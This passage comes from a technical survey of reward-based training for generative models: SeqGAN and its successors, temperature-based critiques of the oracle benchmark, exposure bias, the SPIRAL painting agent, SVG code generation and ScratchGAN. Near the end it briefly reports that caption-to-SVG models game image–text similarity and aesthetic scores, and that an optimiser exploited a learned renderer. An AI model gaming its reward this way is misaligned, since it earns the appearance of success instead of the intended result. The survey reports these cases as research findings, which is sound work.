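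*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) questions whether likelihood is the best objective. It weights the gradient by $p^{-\gamma}$, where $p$ is the probability of success on a question, so that $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary reinforcement learning, $\gamma=1$ gives likelihood, and larger values favour hard questions more strongly than likelihood does. At $p=0.1$, a $\gamma$ of 1.5 would multiply the gradient by about 32. Rare successes also provide the noisiest evidence, and a larger weight amplifies the noise. Zheng shows that the best $\gamma$ depends on this noise, the evaluation metric and how readily training improves performance on each question, and that it can be below 1.

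Zheng supports this with mathematics and stylised curves but reports no training runs. Tajwar and colleagues had in effect already tried $\gamma=0.5$, and MaxRL outperformed it on images, mazes and GSM8K and did at least as well with the larger Qwen model. However, they used identical training settings for both, and Zheng warns that in such comparisons a larger step can look like a better objective.

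## SeqGAN: a real-or-fake classifier as the reward for text

SeqGAN, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses a discriminator's score as the reward for generated text. To their knowledge, it was the first generative adversarial network for sequences of discrete tokens. SeqGAN is now mainly of historical interest, but several successors adopted its design and main benchmark, so a flaw in that benchmark affected their results too.

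### How SeqGAN trains

The agent is the generator, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), with the states, actions and transitions already described for text. Every reward is zero until the sequence is complete, when the generator receives $D(Y)$, the discriminator's score for the whole sequence $Y$. The discriminator is a convolutional network that detects patterns in windows of neighbouring tokens, ranging from one token to the whole sequence.

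Training has six steps:

1. The generator learns from the dataset by maximum likelihood until it stops improving.
2. The generator produces sequences, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones.
3. The generator samples a new sequence.
4. For each prefix of that sequence, the generator writes several alternative endings. The discriminator's average score for the completed sequences becomes the reward for the prefix's last token. This is Monte Carlo completion.
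5. A policy-gradient update raises the probability of each sampled token in proportion to its reward.
6. After one or more such updates, the discriminator trains again, on real sequences and an equal number of newly generated ones. The process then returns to step 3.

SeqGAN depends on the likelihood stage. When Yu and colleagues cut it to 20 epochs (passes through the data), far short of convergence, the adversarial stage improved the generator slowly and unstably. The discriminator confidently rejects the sequences from a nearly random generator, so almost every token gets the same low reward, which gives the update little information about which tokens are better. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Neural Text Generation*, a survey partly by SeqGAN's developers, that likelihood training can be described as the same kind of update, with sequences from the dataset instead of the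 generator and a fixed reward of 1 for every token.

Step 4 deals with credit assignment, working out which tokens were responsible for the final reward. Suppose sequences have four tokens and the generator writes "She drank the chair", which the discriminator scores at 0.05. Plain REINFORCE would weight all four tokens by 0.05, although nothing is wrong with the first three. The table uses invented scores to show what happens with three completions per prefix.

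| Prefix | Completions and their scores | Reward for the last token |
|---|---|---|
| She | She closed the door (0.8), She is very tired (0.6), She green went home (0.1) | 0.50 |
| She drank | She drank some water (0.9), She drank it quickly (0.7), She drank of are (0.2) | 0.60 |
| She drank the | She drank the tea (0.9), She drank the milk (0.8), She drank the slowly (0.1) | 0.60 |
| She drank the chair | none, since the sequence is complete | 0.05 |

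In symbols, the reward for token $y_t$ in a sequence of length $T$ is

$$Q(Y_{1:t-1},y_t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{n=1}^{N}D\big(Y^{(n)}_{1:T}\big) & t<T\\[2ex] D(Y_{1:T}) & t=T\end{cases}$$

where each of the $N$ sequences $Y^{(n)}$ starts with the tokens up to $y_t$ and continues with the generator's own samples.

The reward falls from 0.60 to 0.05 at "chair", which identifies that word as the mistake. SeqGAN's basic update subtracts no baseline, so even "chair" becomes slightly more likely each time the generator samples it. Its probability falls overall only because sampling "tea" or "milk" raises theirs by much more. Subtracting the value of the prefix, 0.60, would give "chair" a weight of −0.55 and lower its probability whenever it is sampled.

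Monte Carlo completion reduces the gradient's noise without changing its average. *Improving Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks by Stepwise Evaluation* (Tuan and Lee, 2018) illustrates the noise with two replies to the question "What's your name?". "I'm John" is a good reply and "I'm sorry" is a poor one, so a reward for the whole sentence pushes the shared prefix "I'm" in opposite directions from one sample to the next. Averaging over completions reduces this variation, but for a single sequence of 20 tokens, $N$ completions at each of the first 19 positions require $190N$ additional tokens. To reduce the computation, Tuan and Lee instead have the discriminator output a score at every position. They train it on the average of those scores and use each score as the reward for its own token.

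Monte Carlo completion may not have been worth the extra computation. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, tuned several versions of SeqGAN separately and asked people to rate their sentences from 1 to 5. The version with Monte Carlo completion averaged 2.78, while the version that gave every token the score of the whole sequence averaged 3.49.

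SeqGAN is also sensitive to how often the discriminator trains. When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times between discriminator updates, it improved quickly at first, but the outdated discriminator then misled it. Training was stable when they updated the generator once and then retrained the discriminator on several new sets of generated sequences. This is consistent with the three-output example, in which a generator that trains against a frozen discriminator ends up producing only C. But if the discriminator becomes too good, as Lu and colleagues explain, it scores every generated sequence close to zero, which leaves almost no gradient.

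### The oracle test and the poems

Nobody can compute how probable a generated sentence is under the true distribution of English. Yu and colleagues therefore built an artificial language whose distribution they knew. They gave an LSTM random parameters, left it untrained and called it the oracle. It supplied 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens each. Each trained generator then produced 100,000 sequences, which they scored by their average negative log-likelihood under the oracle:

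$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{oracle}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_{\text{oracle}}(Y)\big]$$

Lower scores are better. Random tokens scored 10.310, maximum likelihood 9.038 and scheduled sampling 8.985. Policy-gradient training scored 8.946 when its reward was BLEU, the word-overlap metric that MIXER used as its reward for translation. SeqGAN had the best score, 8.736, and kept improving after likelihood training and scheduled sampling levelled off at about 150 epochs.

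Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, report that the oracle's own sequences score 5.750. SeqGAN's gain of 0.302 over likelihood training therefore closed only about 9 percent of the gap to the oracle. Yu and colleagues give a significance level below one in a million, but their test compares the scores of individual sequences, so it doesn't measure how much the result would change if they trained the generators again. Semeniuta and colleagues found that adversarial generators vary considerably from run to run.

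The other main test used real poems. Yu and colleagues trained both kinds of generator on 16,394 Chinese quatrains of 20 characters each, then mixed 20 poems from each generator with 20 real ones. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged whether a person or a machine had written each poem. They attributed 41.65 percent of the likelihood model's poems to people, 53.56 percent of SeqGAN's and 60.11 percent of the real ones, so SeqGAN closed almost two thirds of the gap between the likelihood model and real poems. SeqGAN also scored higher than likelihood training on BLEU for political speeches and folk tunes. The gain for speeches was small when BLEU counted sequences of up to four words, from 0.416 to 0.427.

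The experts' ratings are better evidence than the oracle score because they come from people and concern real text. But the experts judged poems one at a time, and as Semeniuta and colleagues note, such ratings measure the quality of the samples, not whether they cover the variety in the data. A generator that produced only a few excellent poems would score very well.

### How successors changed the reward

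Later systems tried to make the reward more informative. In LeakGAN, Guo and colleagues gave the generator access to the discriminator's internal features at every step. A "manager" module uses these features to choose the direction they should move in, and a "worker" module chooses tokens and earns a reward for moving them that way. *MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) blanks out part of a real text and has the generator fill the gap. The discriminator sees the surrounding text and scores each new word, and the logarithm of that score is the word's reward, so Monte Carlo completion is unnecessary. In *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018) inferred a reward function from the real texts, treating them as examples of expert behaviour. They assume that a text's probability is proportional to $e^{R(Y)}$, where $R(Y)$ is the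 sum of a learned reward for each token. Training raises $R$ on real texts and lowers it on generated ones. The generator maximises $R$ plus its own entropy, which minimises the reverse KL between the generator and the learned distribution.

LeakGAN also addressed the vanishing gradient by replacing the discriminator's scores with rewards based on rank. The highest-scoring sequence in a batch receives a reward near 1 and the lowest-scoring a reward near 0, even if all the scores are low. But ranking magnifies trivial differences. If the generator matched the data and the discriminator's scores differed only by noise, the rewards would still range from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

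On the oracle test, LeakGAN scored 7.038 and the method of Shi and colleagues scored 6.913, both far better than SeqGAN. But LeakGAN's result does not isolate the effect of the reward, because its new architecture was already ahead of the other models after pretraining. Guo and colleagues also lowered the sampling temperature when generating text, which turned out to matter a lot.

Evidence already suggested that adversarial training reduced variety. Shi and colleagues scored image captions with forward BLEU, which measures how closely generated captions match real ones, and backward BLEU, which measures how well they cover the real ones. For sequences of up to two words, SeqGAN scored higher than likelihood training on forward BLEU (0.821 to 0.798) but lower on backward BLEU (0.682 to 0.801). LeakGAN's forward score of 0.914 was higher than the 0.836 of real captions, which suggests that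 it relied on safe, common phrases. Shi and colleagues' own generator beat likelihood training on both forward BLEU (0.829) and backward BLEU (0.868), perhaps because its objective includes entropy.

MaskGAN also trades variety for quality. In blind comparisons of short film reviews, paid raters preferred MaskGAN's text in 44.3 percent of cases and its likelihood-trained counterpart's in 18.3 percent, with no preference in the rest. But 88.2 percent of the four-word sequences in MaskGAN's output were distinct, compared with 92.6 percent for the counterpart. Reward training also raised its perplexity on real text to 400, from roughly 100 or less after pretraining. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word, so a rise means the model assigns less probability to real sentences. Fedus and colleagues argue that perplexity is a poor guide to sample quality, and the raters'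 preferences support them. However, a likelihood-trained model sampled at a lower temperature could show the same pattern, and the raters did not see one.

### The temperature objection

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, made the main criticism of this work, which is that the oracle score takes no account of diversity. The score can be split into two parts:

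$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{oracle}}=\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{oracle}})+H(p_\theta),$$

where $H$ is the generator's entropy. A generator can lower its score by matching the oracle more closely or simply by becoming less varied. In the three-output example, a perfect copy of the data scores 1.03, while a generator that always produces A scores 0.69 and wins. Yu and colleagues based the measure on Huszár's argument about how natural a sample looks to an observer, but they left out the entropy term that he had added to preserve diversity.

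Lowering the sampling temperature exploits this weakness without any training. Dividing the model's next-token scores by a temperature $\alpha$ before the softmax raises each probability to the power $1/\alpha$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\alpha=0.4$, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.72, 0.20 and 0.07, and the perfect copy's score improves from 1.03 to 0.86. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Caccia and colleagues sampled from a model of news text at different temperatures. Sentences at 2.0 were nonsense, those at 0.7 were fluent and reasonably varied, and at zero the model repeated one sentence about a company's share price.

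An ordinary likelihood model scored 9.40 on the oracle test at a temperature of 1.0, 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001.

| Generator | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 10.310 |
| Likelihood, temperature 1.0 (Caccia and colleagues) | 9.40 |
| Likelihood (Yu and colleagues) | 9.038 |
| Scheduled sampling | 8.985 |
| BLEU as reward | 8.946 |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 |
| LeakGAN | 7.038 |
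| Inverse reinforcement learning (Shi and colleagues) | 6.913 |
| The oracle's own sequences | 5.750 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The last two rows have lower, and therefore better, scores than the oracle. Because the KL term is never negative, a score below the oracle's entropy proves that the generator is less varied than the oracle. The model with the best score in the table, at a temperature of 0.001, produces essentially one sequence over and over.

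Caccia and colleagues' likelihood baseline was weaker than SeqGAN's at ordinary temperature, so their result doesn't come from a stronger starting point. The two baselines differ by 0.36, which is more than the 0.30 by which SeqGAN beat its own baseline. An improvement of that size could easily come from implementation details.

A likelihood model that scores well when sampled at low temperature is not a good generator either, so Caccia and colleagues used a temperature sweep to make the comparison fairer. They sample from each generator at a range of temperatures, measure quality and diversity at each one, and plot the results as a curve. A generator whose curve is better throughout is preferable whatever balance of quality and diversity a user wants, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on that balance.

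To give adversarial training its best chance, they built their own system on SeqGAN's design and added options from its successors, including LeakGAN's shared features, rewards for each token, a learned baseline, an entropy bonus and alternating adversarial and likelihood training. They searched 300 combinations of settings for this system and only one-sixth as many for the likelihood model. Their system outperformed the official versions of SeqGAN and LeakGAN, but the likelihood model beat all three across the whole range of quality and diversity.

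The result on news text was similar. At a temperature of 0.8, the likelihood model had a BLEU score of 0.32 and LeakGAN had 0.27, counting sequences of up to five words. The likelihood model's sentences also overlapped less with one another, with a self-BLEU of 0.41 against 0.51. SeqGAN's sentences were more varied than either model's, with a self-BLEU of 0.27, but their BLEU was only 0.09. Because BLEU can miss incoherence, Caccia and colleagues also trained a separate language model on each generator's output and tested it on real text. The likelihood model again did best on this test, which penalises both poor sentences and missing variety.

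Lowering the temperature is an imperfect way to trade variety for quality because it acts on each next-token choice separately and reduces variety most at the start of a sentence. Caccia and colleagues tried two less biased methods, which gave slightly better results but took much more computation, and likelihood training still performed better. However, they compared Shi and colleagues' method only by its published oracle score, so the sweep did not test its apparent gains in both quality and coverage.

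The generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as the adversarial stage began, and the best adversarial settings combined a long likelihood stage with the smallest learning rate. Semeniuta and colleagues also found that small learning rates worked best, which they interpreted as a preference for hardly any adversarial training. In principle, SeqGAN's reward should not cause this loss of variety, since a perfect and constantly updated discriminator would lead the generator to the data distribution. The likely causes are a discriminator that lags behind the generator and noisy gradients estimated from few samples.

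In *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*, Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019) repeated the oracle test with 50,000 training sequences. SeqGAN again beat likelihood training on the oracle score, 163.2 to 167.0. (These are totals for 20 tokens, whereas the scores in the table are evidently averages per token.) But its negative log-likelihood on held-out sequences was worse, at 155.4 against 141.9. That measure favours the likelihood model, which trains on it directly, so they also computed a symmetric distance between each generator and the oracle. By this measure too, SeqGAN was a worse match for the distribution it was supposed to learn, with a distance of 10.08 against 7.11.

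Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, approximated the probabilities that adversarial generators assign to text and found that the generators performed substantially worse than the best likelihood models. Semeniuta and colleagues compared the whole-sequence version of SeqGAN with a likelihood model and concluded that neither was convincingly better. This version of SeqGAN had a slightly higher human rating, 3.49 against 3.37, but the difference was well within the variation between runs, and it covered the data less well. Semeniuta and colleagues did not vary the temperature.

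### Early evidence on exposure bias

SeqGAN was originally meant to address exposure bias, which an adversarial generator avoids because it trains on its own samples. Caccia and colleagues reasoned that if exposure bias were the main cause of poor text, likelihood training should do worst on long sequences, but it outperformed adversarial training there too. They concluded that exposure bias was less serious than the difficulty of adversarial training on discrete tokens.

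Their results undercut the claim that SeqGAN and its early successors had overtaken likelihood training. They are weaker evidence about exposure bias, because they compare complete training methods. Training on its own prefixes may have helped the generator, but the unreliable reward may have hurt it more. The results also don't show that a discriminator's reward can never work for text. ScratchGAN later trained a text generator without any likelihood stage, and researchers returned to discriminator rewards once large language models could act as the judge.

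In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) examined how serious exposure bias is separately from whether other training methods do better. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles by maximum likelihood and had it continue prefixes of real text and prefixes it had generated itself. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should be much better, and the advantage should grow with prefix length.

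Tianxing He and colleagues divided the BLEU score of text generated after real prefixes by the score after the model's own prefixes, so a ratio above 1 would indicate exposure bias. For prefixes of 20 to 60 words, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003, with no upward trend. Their other measures of quality and diversity also differed by less than one percent. In a separate test, they compared the model's next-word probabilities with a known distribution and estimated the loss from exposure bias at about one or two percent. They sampled at ordinary temperature in all the tests because a lower temperature would have improved the model's own prefixes and hidden part of the problem.

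BLEU is a crude measure, and a ratio near 1 might only mean that it can't detect the damage. He et al. therefore shuffled the words of the real prefixes. The ratio of the score after intact prefixes to the score after shuffled ones was 1.06 for 20-word prefixes and 1.10 for 60-word prefixes, so BLEU could detect a badly damaged prefix. Even after shuffled prefixes, the model wrote fairly good sentences. He et al. call this self-recovery, the opposite of the accumulating error that exposure bias was supposed to cause.

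## SPIRAL: painting with a drawing program, without recorded strokes

Unlike text, finished images don't record the steps that could produce them. In *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning*, Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) trained SPIRAL, an agent that sends commands to an ordinary painting program and learns only from finished images.

### Why likelihood training is unavailable

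Let $a=(a_1,\dots,a_N)$ be a sequence of commands and $\mathcal R$ the renderer, the program that turns commands into a picture. The probability that the model produces an image $x$ is

$$p_\theta(x)=\sum_{a\,:\,\mathcal R(a)=x}\pi_\theta(a).$$

If someone had recorded the commands behind each image, training could raise $\pi_\theta(a)$ directly. Sketch-RNN, an earlier model of hand drawings, learned from recorded strokes this way. Without a record, likelihood training needs the whole sum over command sequences, just as it would need a sum over every reasoning trace in a mathematics problem. In one of SPIRAL's tasks, building a 3D scene from simple objects, each of the 20 commands has 589,824 possible settings, so there are about $10^{115}$ sequences. For a photograph, the sum is also zero, because no sequence of 20 brushstrokes reproduces it exactly, and its logarithm is minus infinity.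 Allowing for random noise between painting and photograph would make the logarithm finite, but training would still need the sum.

The renderer also supplies no derivatives, so backpropagation can't pass from the picture to the commands, but the policy gradient doesn't need them.

### One painting and one training step

An episode starts with a blank canvas and the brush in the upper left corner. The agent, a recurrent network, takes in the canvas and its previous command, then samples the next command as eight discrete choices, each depending on the ones before. Two are positions on a 32 × 32 grid, one for the end of the stroke and one for a control point that bends it. Five set the pressure, the brush size and the amounts of red, green and blue. The last determines whether the brush paints or only moves. The painting program, libmypaint, draws the stroke and returns the new canvas. After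 20 commands, the discriminator scores the final canvas, and that score is the only reward.

SPIRAL uses a Wasserstein discriminator, which outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. Training widens the gap between the discriminator's average score for real images and its average score for paintings, while a penalty limits how sharply the score can change between similar images. Ganin and colleagues found the original adversarial objective hard to optimise here, and the Wasserstein version seemed to work better when the paintings were very different from the real images.

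The update weights each command by the final score minus a learned prediction of that score, made just before the command. In an invented example, the final score is 0.3. The prediction before the first stroke was 0.2, so that stroke gets a weight of +0.1. The eleventh stroke was harmless, but the prediction before it was 0.55, so it gets −0.25. The twelfth stroke smeared an eye, and the prediction before it was 0.6, so it gets −0.3. The prediction helps to locate the mistake, but harmless strokes still receive much of the negative weight.

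Painting is slow, so SPIRAL divides the work among processes that run at the same time:

1. Up to 64 actors paint continuously and send off their episodes.
2. A policy learner collects 64 episodes and updates the agent, with an entropy bonus to encourage exploration.
3. A discriminator learner compares random real images with recent paintings from a buffer, and updates the discriminator more often than the policy learner updates the agent.

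Because of the buffer, some of the paintings come from slightly older versions of the agent, but the discriminator can keep ahead of the agent without waiting for new ones. Twelve such set-ups, with 768 actors in total, ran together to tune the learning rate and the entropy bonus.

### Painting with and without a target

In unconditional generation, the agent has no target image, and the discriminator compares its paintings as a group with the dataset. Only this task requires the agent to match a distribution. In reconstruction, the agent receives an image to copy, and the discriminator is given either the target paired with the painting or the target paired with itself. The correct output is therefore known for every input, but the agent isn't given the strokes that would produce it.

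Ganin and colleagues used four datasets, all scaled to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Dataset | Contents | Without a target | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 handwritten digits | Recognisable digits | Accurate |
| Omniglot | 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, 20 examples of each | Poorer than for digits | Convincing |
| CelebA | Over 200,000 celebrity photographs | No result | Blurry, with the right layout and colours |
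| MuJoCo Scenes | 50,000 images of up to five 3D objects | Not attempted | Nearly perfect |

The evidence for generation without a target is therefore limited to sample digits and characters, with no measure of how well they cover the data. The digit agent's reward also included small penalties for lifting the brush and for leaving the canvas blank.

The measured results concern reconstruction. Ganin and colleagues compared the discriminator's score with a simpler reward, the pixel distance between painting and target. Surprisingly, the agent trained on the discriminator's score ended with the smaller pixel distance on every dataset. The agent trained on pixel distance never learned sensible reconstructions of Omniglot characters or faces, and it failed on the 3D scenes.

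In theory, the pixel-distance and discriminator rewards both favour a perfect copy, and pixel distance is one of the optimal discriminators for this task. But they differ in how they guide the agent towards that copy. If the target is a black circle and the agent draws a circle elsewhere on the canvas, the pixel distance stays the same until the two overlap, so moving closer doesn't improve the reward. In a small test with circles, a trained discriminator's output changed smoothly with position, so it could guide the agent towards the target.

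A conventional random search on 100 of the 3D scenes also failed after thousands of attempts per image, whereas SPIRAL needed a single pass. SPIRAL's weakness was credit assignment. On faces, the agent often spent the first half of an episode making strokes that it painted over in the second half.

### The 2019 follow-up

Mellor, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL*, addressed this by scoring the canvas after every stroke. The reward for a stroke is the change in the discriminator's score:

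$$r_t=D(C_t)-D(C_{t-1}),$$

where $C_t$ is the canvas after stroke $t$. Over an episode, the intermediate scores cancel and leave the final score minus that of the blank canvas. The best policy is therefore the same as before, provided that later rewards count in full.

If three strokes move the score from −2.0 to −1.2, −1.5 and −0.4, they earn +0.8, −0.3 and +1.1. The second stroke makes the picture worse but may prepare for the third. If later rewards count in full, the second stroke's total is +0.8. With a discount of 0.9 per step it is +0.69, and if only the immediate reward counts, it is −0.3. Discounting makes the agent favor immediate rewards, but it also reduces the noise from distant strokes. In long episodes, any discount from 0 to 0.99 worked well. An agent trained without the new reward wasted the first 156 of its 199 steps, while agents trained with it used up to 1,000.

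There were three other changes. The discriminator returned to the original adversarial objective, with a different limit on how steeply its output could change with its input. Ten agents shared one discriminator, so each agent could specialise in part of the data. For reconstruction, the discriminator received half of the target beside the opposite half of the painting, because with whole images it could distinguish a painted copy from the target by checking whether every pixel matched.

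Unconditional agents could now paint faces. With 17 strokes, some drew a circle for the head, dots for the eyes and single lines for the nose and mouth, although they had trained only on photographs. With 1,000 strokes, the faces began to look realistic. Mellor and colleagues attribute the simplified style to the limits of the brush and the number of strokes.

Those limits also prevent the agent from matching the data distribution, which is the ideal endpoint of the adversarial game. The discriminator could always tell paintings from photographs with high confidence. Training still worked because a discriminator with limited steepness continues to rank bad paintings below better ones. But when agents had to imitate colour photographs with a black brush, or grey ones with an opaque black pen, each produced only minor variations on a single face. Mellor and colleagues describe their results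 as mostly qualitative and picked samples to show what is possible. The results are therefore evidence that an agent can learn to paint without recorded strokes or a target, but not that it reproduces the variety of real faces.

### Does a differentiable renderer make this unnecessary?

SPIRAL treats the painting program as a black box. In *Learning to Paint With Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Heng and Zhou (2019) instead trained a neural network to imitate a painting program, by rendering random strokes with ordinary graphics software and having the network predict the resulting images. Because this network is differentiable, its gradient shows which way to shift a stroke to improve the picture, whereas SPIRAL receives only a score for the picture.

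With 20 opaque strokes on CelebA, Huang and colleagues' method had a third of SPIRAL's pixel distance. Training took about 40 hours on one graphics processor, plus 5 to 15 hours for the renderer. The comparison with SPIRAL doesn't isolate the effect of the differentiable renderer, since they also rewarded every step, used continuous stroke settings and predicted several strokes at once. Their ablation isolates its effect better. Without the differentiable renderer, the same algorithm had 20 times the pixel distance, or five times after they improved its critic. Even this may overstate the renderer's advantage, because the algorithm, DDPG, performed poorly at painting when it had no renderer to differentiate.

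For copying an image with continuous strokes, the objection to SPIRAL's method is sound. But it doesn't justify a return to likelihood training, because there are still no recorded strokes to train on. Huang and colleagues still used reinforcement learning. Their agent maximises a discriminator's reward over the whole painting, and they too found that this reward led to a smaller pixel distance than using pixel distance itself as the reward. Some later systems dropped reinforcement learning. Paint Transformer predicts strokes directly and backpropagates an image loss through its renderer, and *AttentionPainter* (2024), which also predicts strokes directly, cites the instability of reinforcement learning as a limit on its use.

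Mellor and colleagues list cases where a learned renderer fits poorly. Some choices are discrete, such as whether to lift the brush. Some programs have a hidden state. For example, their agents also learned to use Fluid Paint, which simulates the flow of wet paint, and the paint's velocity isn't visible on the canvas. The renderer must also be accurate. In *Spline-FRIDA* (2024), a paper on a painting robot, an optimiser exploited a learned renderer's blotchy predictions to make small dots, which looked quite different when the robot painted them. These difficulties don't rule out learned renderers. *IMPASTO* (2026) plans a robot's oil-paint strokes through a learned model of the canvas, though its final experiments controlled the state of the brush and paint because real strokes vary randomly.

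### Rewards from rendered code

Most recent work in this line replaces the painting agent with a language model that writes drawing code, usually SVG, a text format that lists the shapes in an image. SVG already has a differentiable renderer, DiffVG, which allows gradient descent to adjust the coordinates of shapes. The obstacle is now the generator rather than the renderer, because the gradient can't pass through the sampling of discrete tokens, as Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*.

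Unlike brushstrokes, SVG code is available in bulk, so a model can start with likelihood training. Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 1.7 million pairs of images and code, then used GRPO to reward similarity between the rendered code and the input image. Fine-tuning cut the pixel error from 23.10 to 8.60, and reward training then cut it to 4.01. Reward training without fine-tuning reached only 14.23. Likelihood training teaches the model to write SVG, but it also penalises code that draws the same picture as the reference in a different way, and rewarding the rendered image removes that penalty.

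*IR4RL* (Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues, 2026) brings back the stroke-by-stroke reward. It renders the unfinished code after each drawing command and rewards the change in similarity to the target. The table gives its results for a 4-billion-parameter model, alongside two methods that optimise the shapes for each image separately.

| Method | Pixel error, illustrations | Pixel error, icons | Code length, illustrations (tokens) |
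|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.11 | 5.80 | 11,300 |
| Then reward for the final image | 5.08 | 4.12 | 5,700 |
| Then reward for each command | 2.27 | 2.20 | 3,500 |
| Then both rewards | 1.17 | 1.23 | 2,500 |
| LIVE (per-image optimisation) | 0.72 | 0.86 | 8,400 |
| DiffVG (per-image optimisation) | 0.35 | 0.44 | 79,600 |

Rendering the unfinished code takes about half of the training time, but the method still does better when both versions train for the same amount of time. Discounting distant rewards helped, as it did in the SPIRAL follow-up. Differentiable rendering still gives the lowest pixel error, but it produces much longer code, and LIVE took about 20 minutes per image in the tests by Rodriguez and colleagues.

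Most of these models write all their code without seeing the picture it produces, whereas SPIRAL's agent receives the canvas after every stroke. Ganin and colleagues found that a version without the canvas did somewhat worse on digits. *RefineSVG* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) partly restores this feedback by showing the model its rendered first draft and a map of the errors, then rewarding the corrected version.

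A fixed reward does little harm to variety when the model is given a target image, because only one picture is right, but many pictures can fit a caption. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on captions without any reference code. They rewarded it when its code rendered properly and the picture matched the caption according to an image–text model. Its score for combining objects, colours and positions correctly rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100. The choice of reward model affected both variety and quality, and adding a reward for similarity to a reference image tended to reduce variety.

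Models can also learn to exploit fixed rewards when drawing from captions. *RULER* (Ran, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that models game image–text similarity and aesthetic scores, which were designed for natural images. It instead uses a judge model to score each picture against six criteria written for its caption. Training with this reward raised the average score on illustrations from 0.432 to 0.693, although that score comes from the same kind of rubric as the reward. SPIRAL's discriminator keeps learning from the agent's latest paintings, so it can learn to reject a trick that once fooled it. These SVG systems give up that protection to keep the reward fixed during training.

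## ScratchGAN: training a text generator on reward alone

SeqGAN and most of its successors began with likelihood training and used the discriminator's reward only to fine-tune the generator. In 2019, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues at DeepMind built ScratchGAN to test whether a text generator could be trained on reward from the start, with no likelihood stage.

### Why a random generator learns so little

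ScratchGAN's first dataset, EMNLP2017 News, has about 300,000 sentences of up to 50 words, with a vocabulary of 5,700 words. A vocabulary of that size allows about $10^{75}$ sequences of 20 words, and an untrained generator picks among them almost at random. One early sample began "because kicking firm transparency accommodation Tim earnings While". A discriminator soon scores every such sentence near zero, so the rewards hardly distinguish better words from worse ones, as in SeqGAN with too little pretraining. If the reward comes only at the end of the sentence, credit assignment is also a problem.

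Even with better sampling, the policy gradient would still be small when the right word is unlikely. As with rare correct answers, it equals the likelihood gradient multiplied by $p$, the current probability of the right word. With 5,700 equally likely words, it is 5,700 times smaller. *Planning to Learn* (2026) isolates this effect with an image classifier, where summing over all the labels gives the exact policy gradient and removes the effects of exploration and sampling noise. Training with the exact policy gradient reached an expected accuracy of 4.2 percent, compared with 62 percent for cross-entropy. Both used the same learning rate, so part of the difference may come from the size of the steps.

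*Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training* (Press, Bar and colleagues, 2017) had earlier simplified the problem by generating 32 characters at a time instead of whole words. It also avoided the policy gradient by passing a weighted average of characters from each step to the next, which let the discriminator's gradient reach the generator. The basic version produced strings of repeated symbols. The best version trained on gradually longer sequences and had the generator add single characters to real text, so it used real prefixes, as teacher forcing does. It wrote lines such as "Researchers have played people a", and 3.8 percent of its four-word sequences appeared in held-out text.

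### How ScratchGAN trains

ScratchGAN's discriminator is a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and estimates, after each word, whether the prefix so far is real. Even a bad generator sometimes opens with a plausible word or two, so some prefixes score better than others from the start of training. Scoring prefixes this way also takes less computation than SeqGAN's Monte Carlo completion. MaskGAN and one version of SeqGAN had already used rewards for each word, but after likelihood pretraining.

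The reward for word $x_t$, and the total that weights its update, are

$$r_t=2D(x_t\mid x_{<t})-1,\qquad R_t=\sum_{s=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,s-t}r_s.$$

The reward runs from −1 to +1 and is zero when the discriminator cannot distinguish real text from generated text. The discount $\gamma$ sets the weight of later rewards. The table uses "She drank the chair" again, with invented discriminator scores.

| Word | $D$ | $r_t$ | $R_t$ with $\gamma=0.23$ | $R_t$ with $\gamma=0.79$ |
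|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.29 | +0.25 |
| drank | 0.7 | +0.4 | +0.40 | +0.06 |
| the | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.02 | −0.43 |
| chair | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

The discount of 0.23 worked best on the news dataset, and 0.79 worked best on WikiText-103, a set of almost four million sentences from Wikipedia. At 0.23, most of the penalty stays on "chair", and a reward three words ahead counts for only about 1 percent of its value. At 0.79, much of the penalty passes back to "the".

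De Masson d'Autume and colleagues report that bounding the reward stabilises training. The ratio $D/(1-D)$ would reproduce the likelihood gradient, but it is 99 when $D$ is 0.99, so one high-scoring sample could dominate a batch. The bounded reward for the same sample is 0.98. With this reward, the update no longer matches the likelihood gradient, even if the discriminator is perfect.

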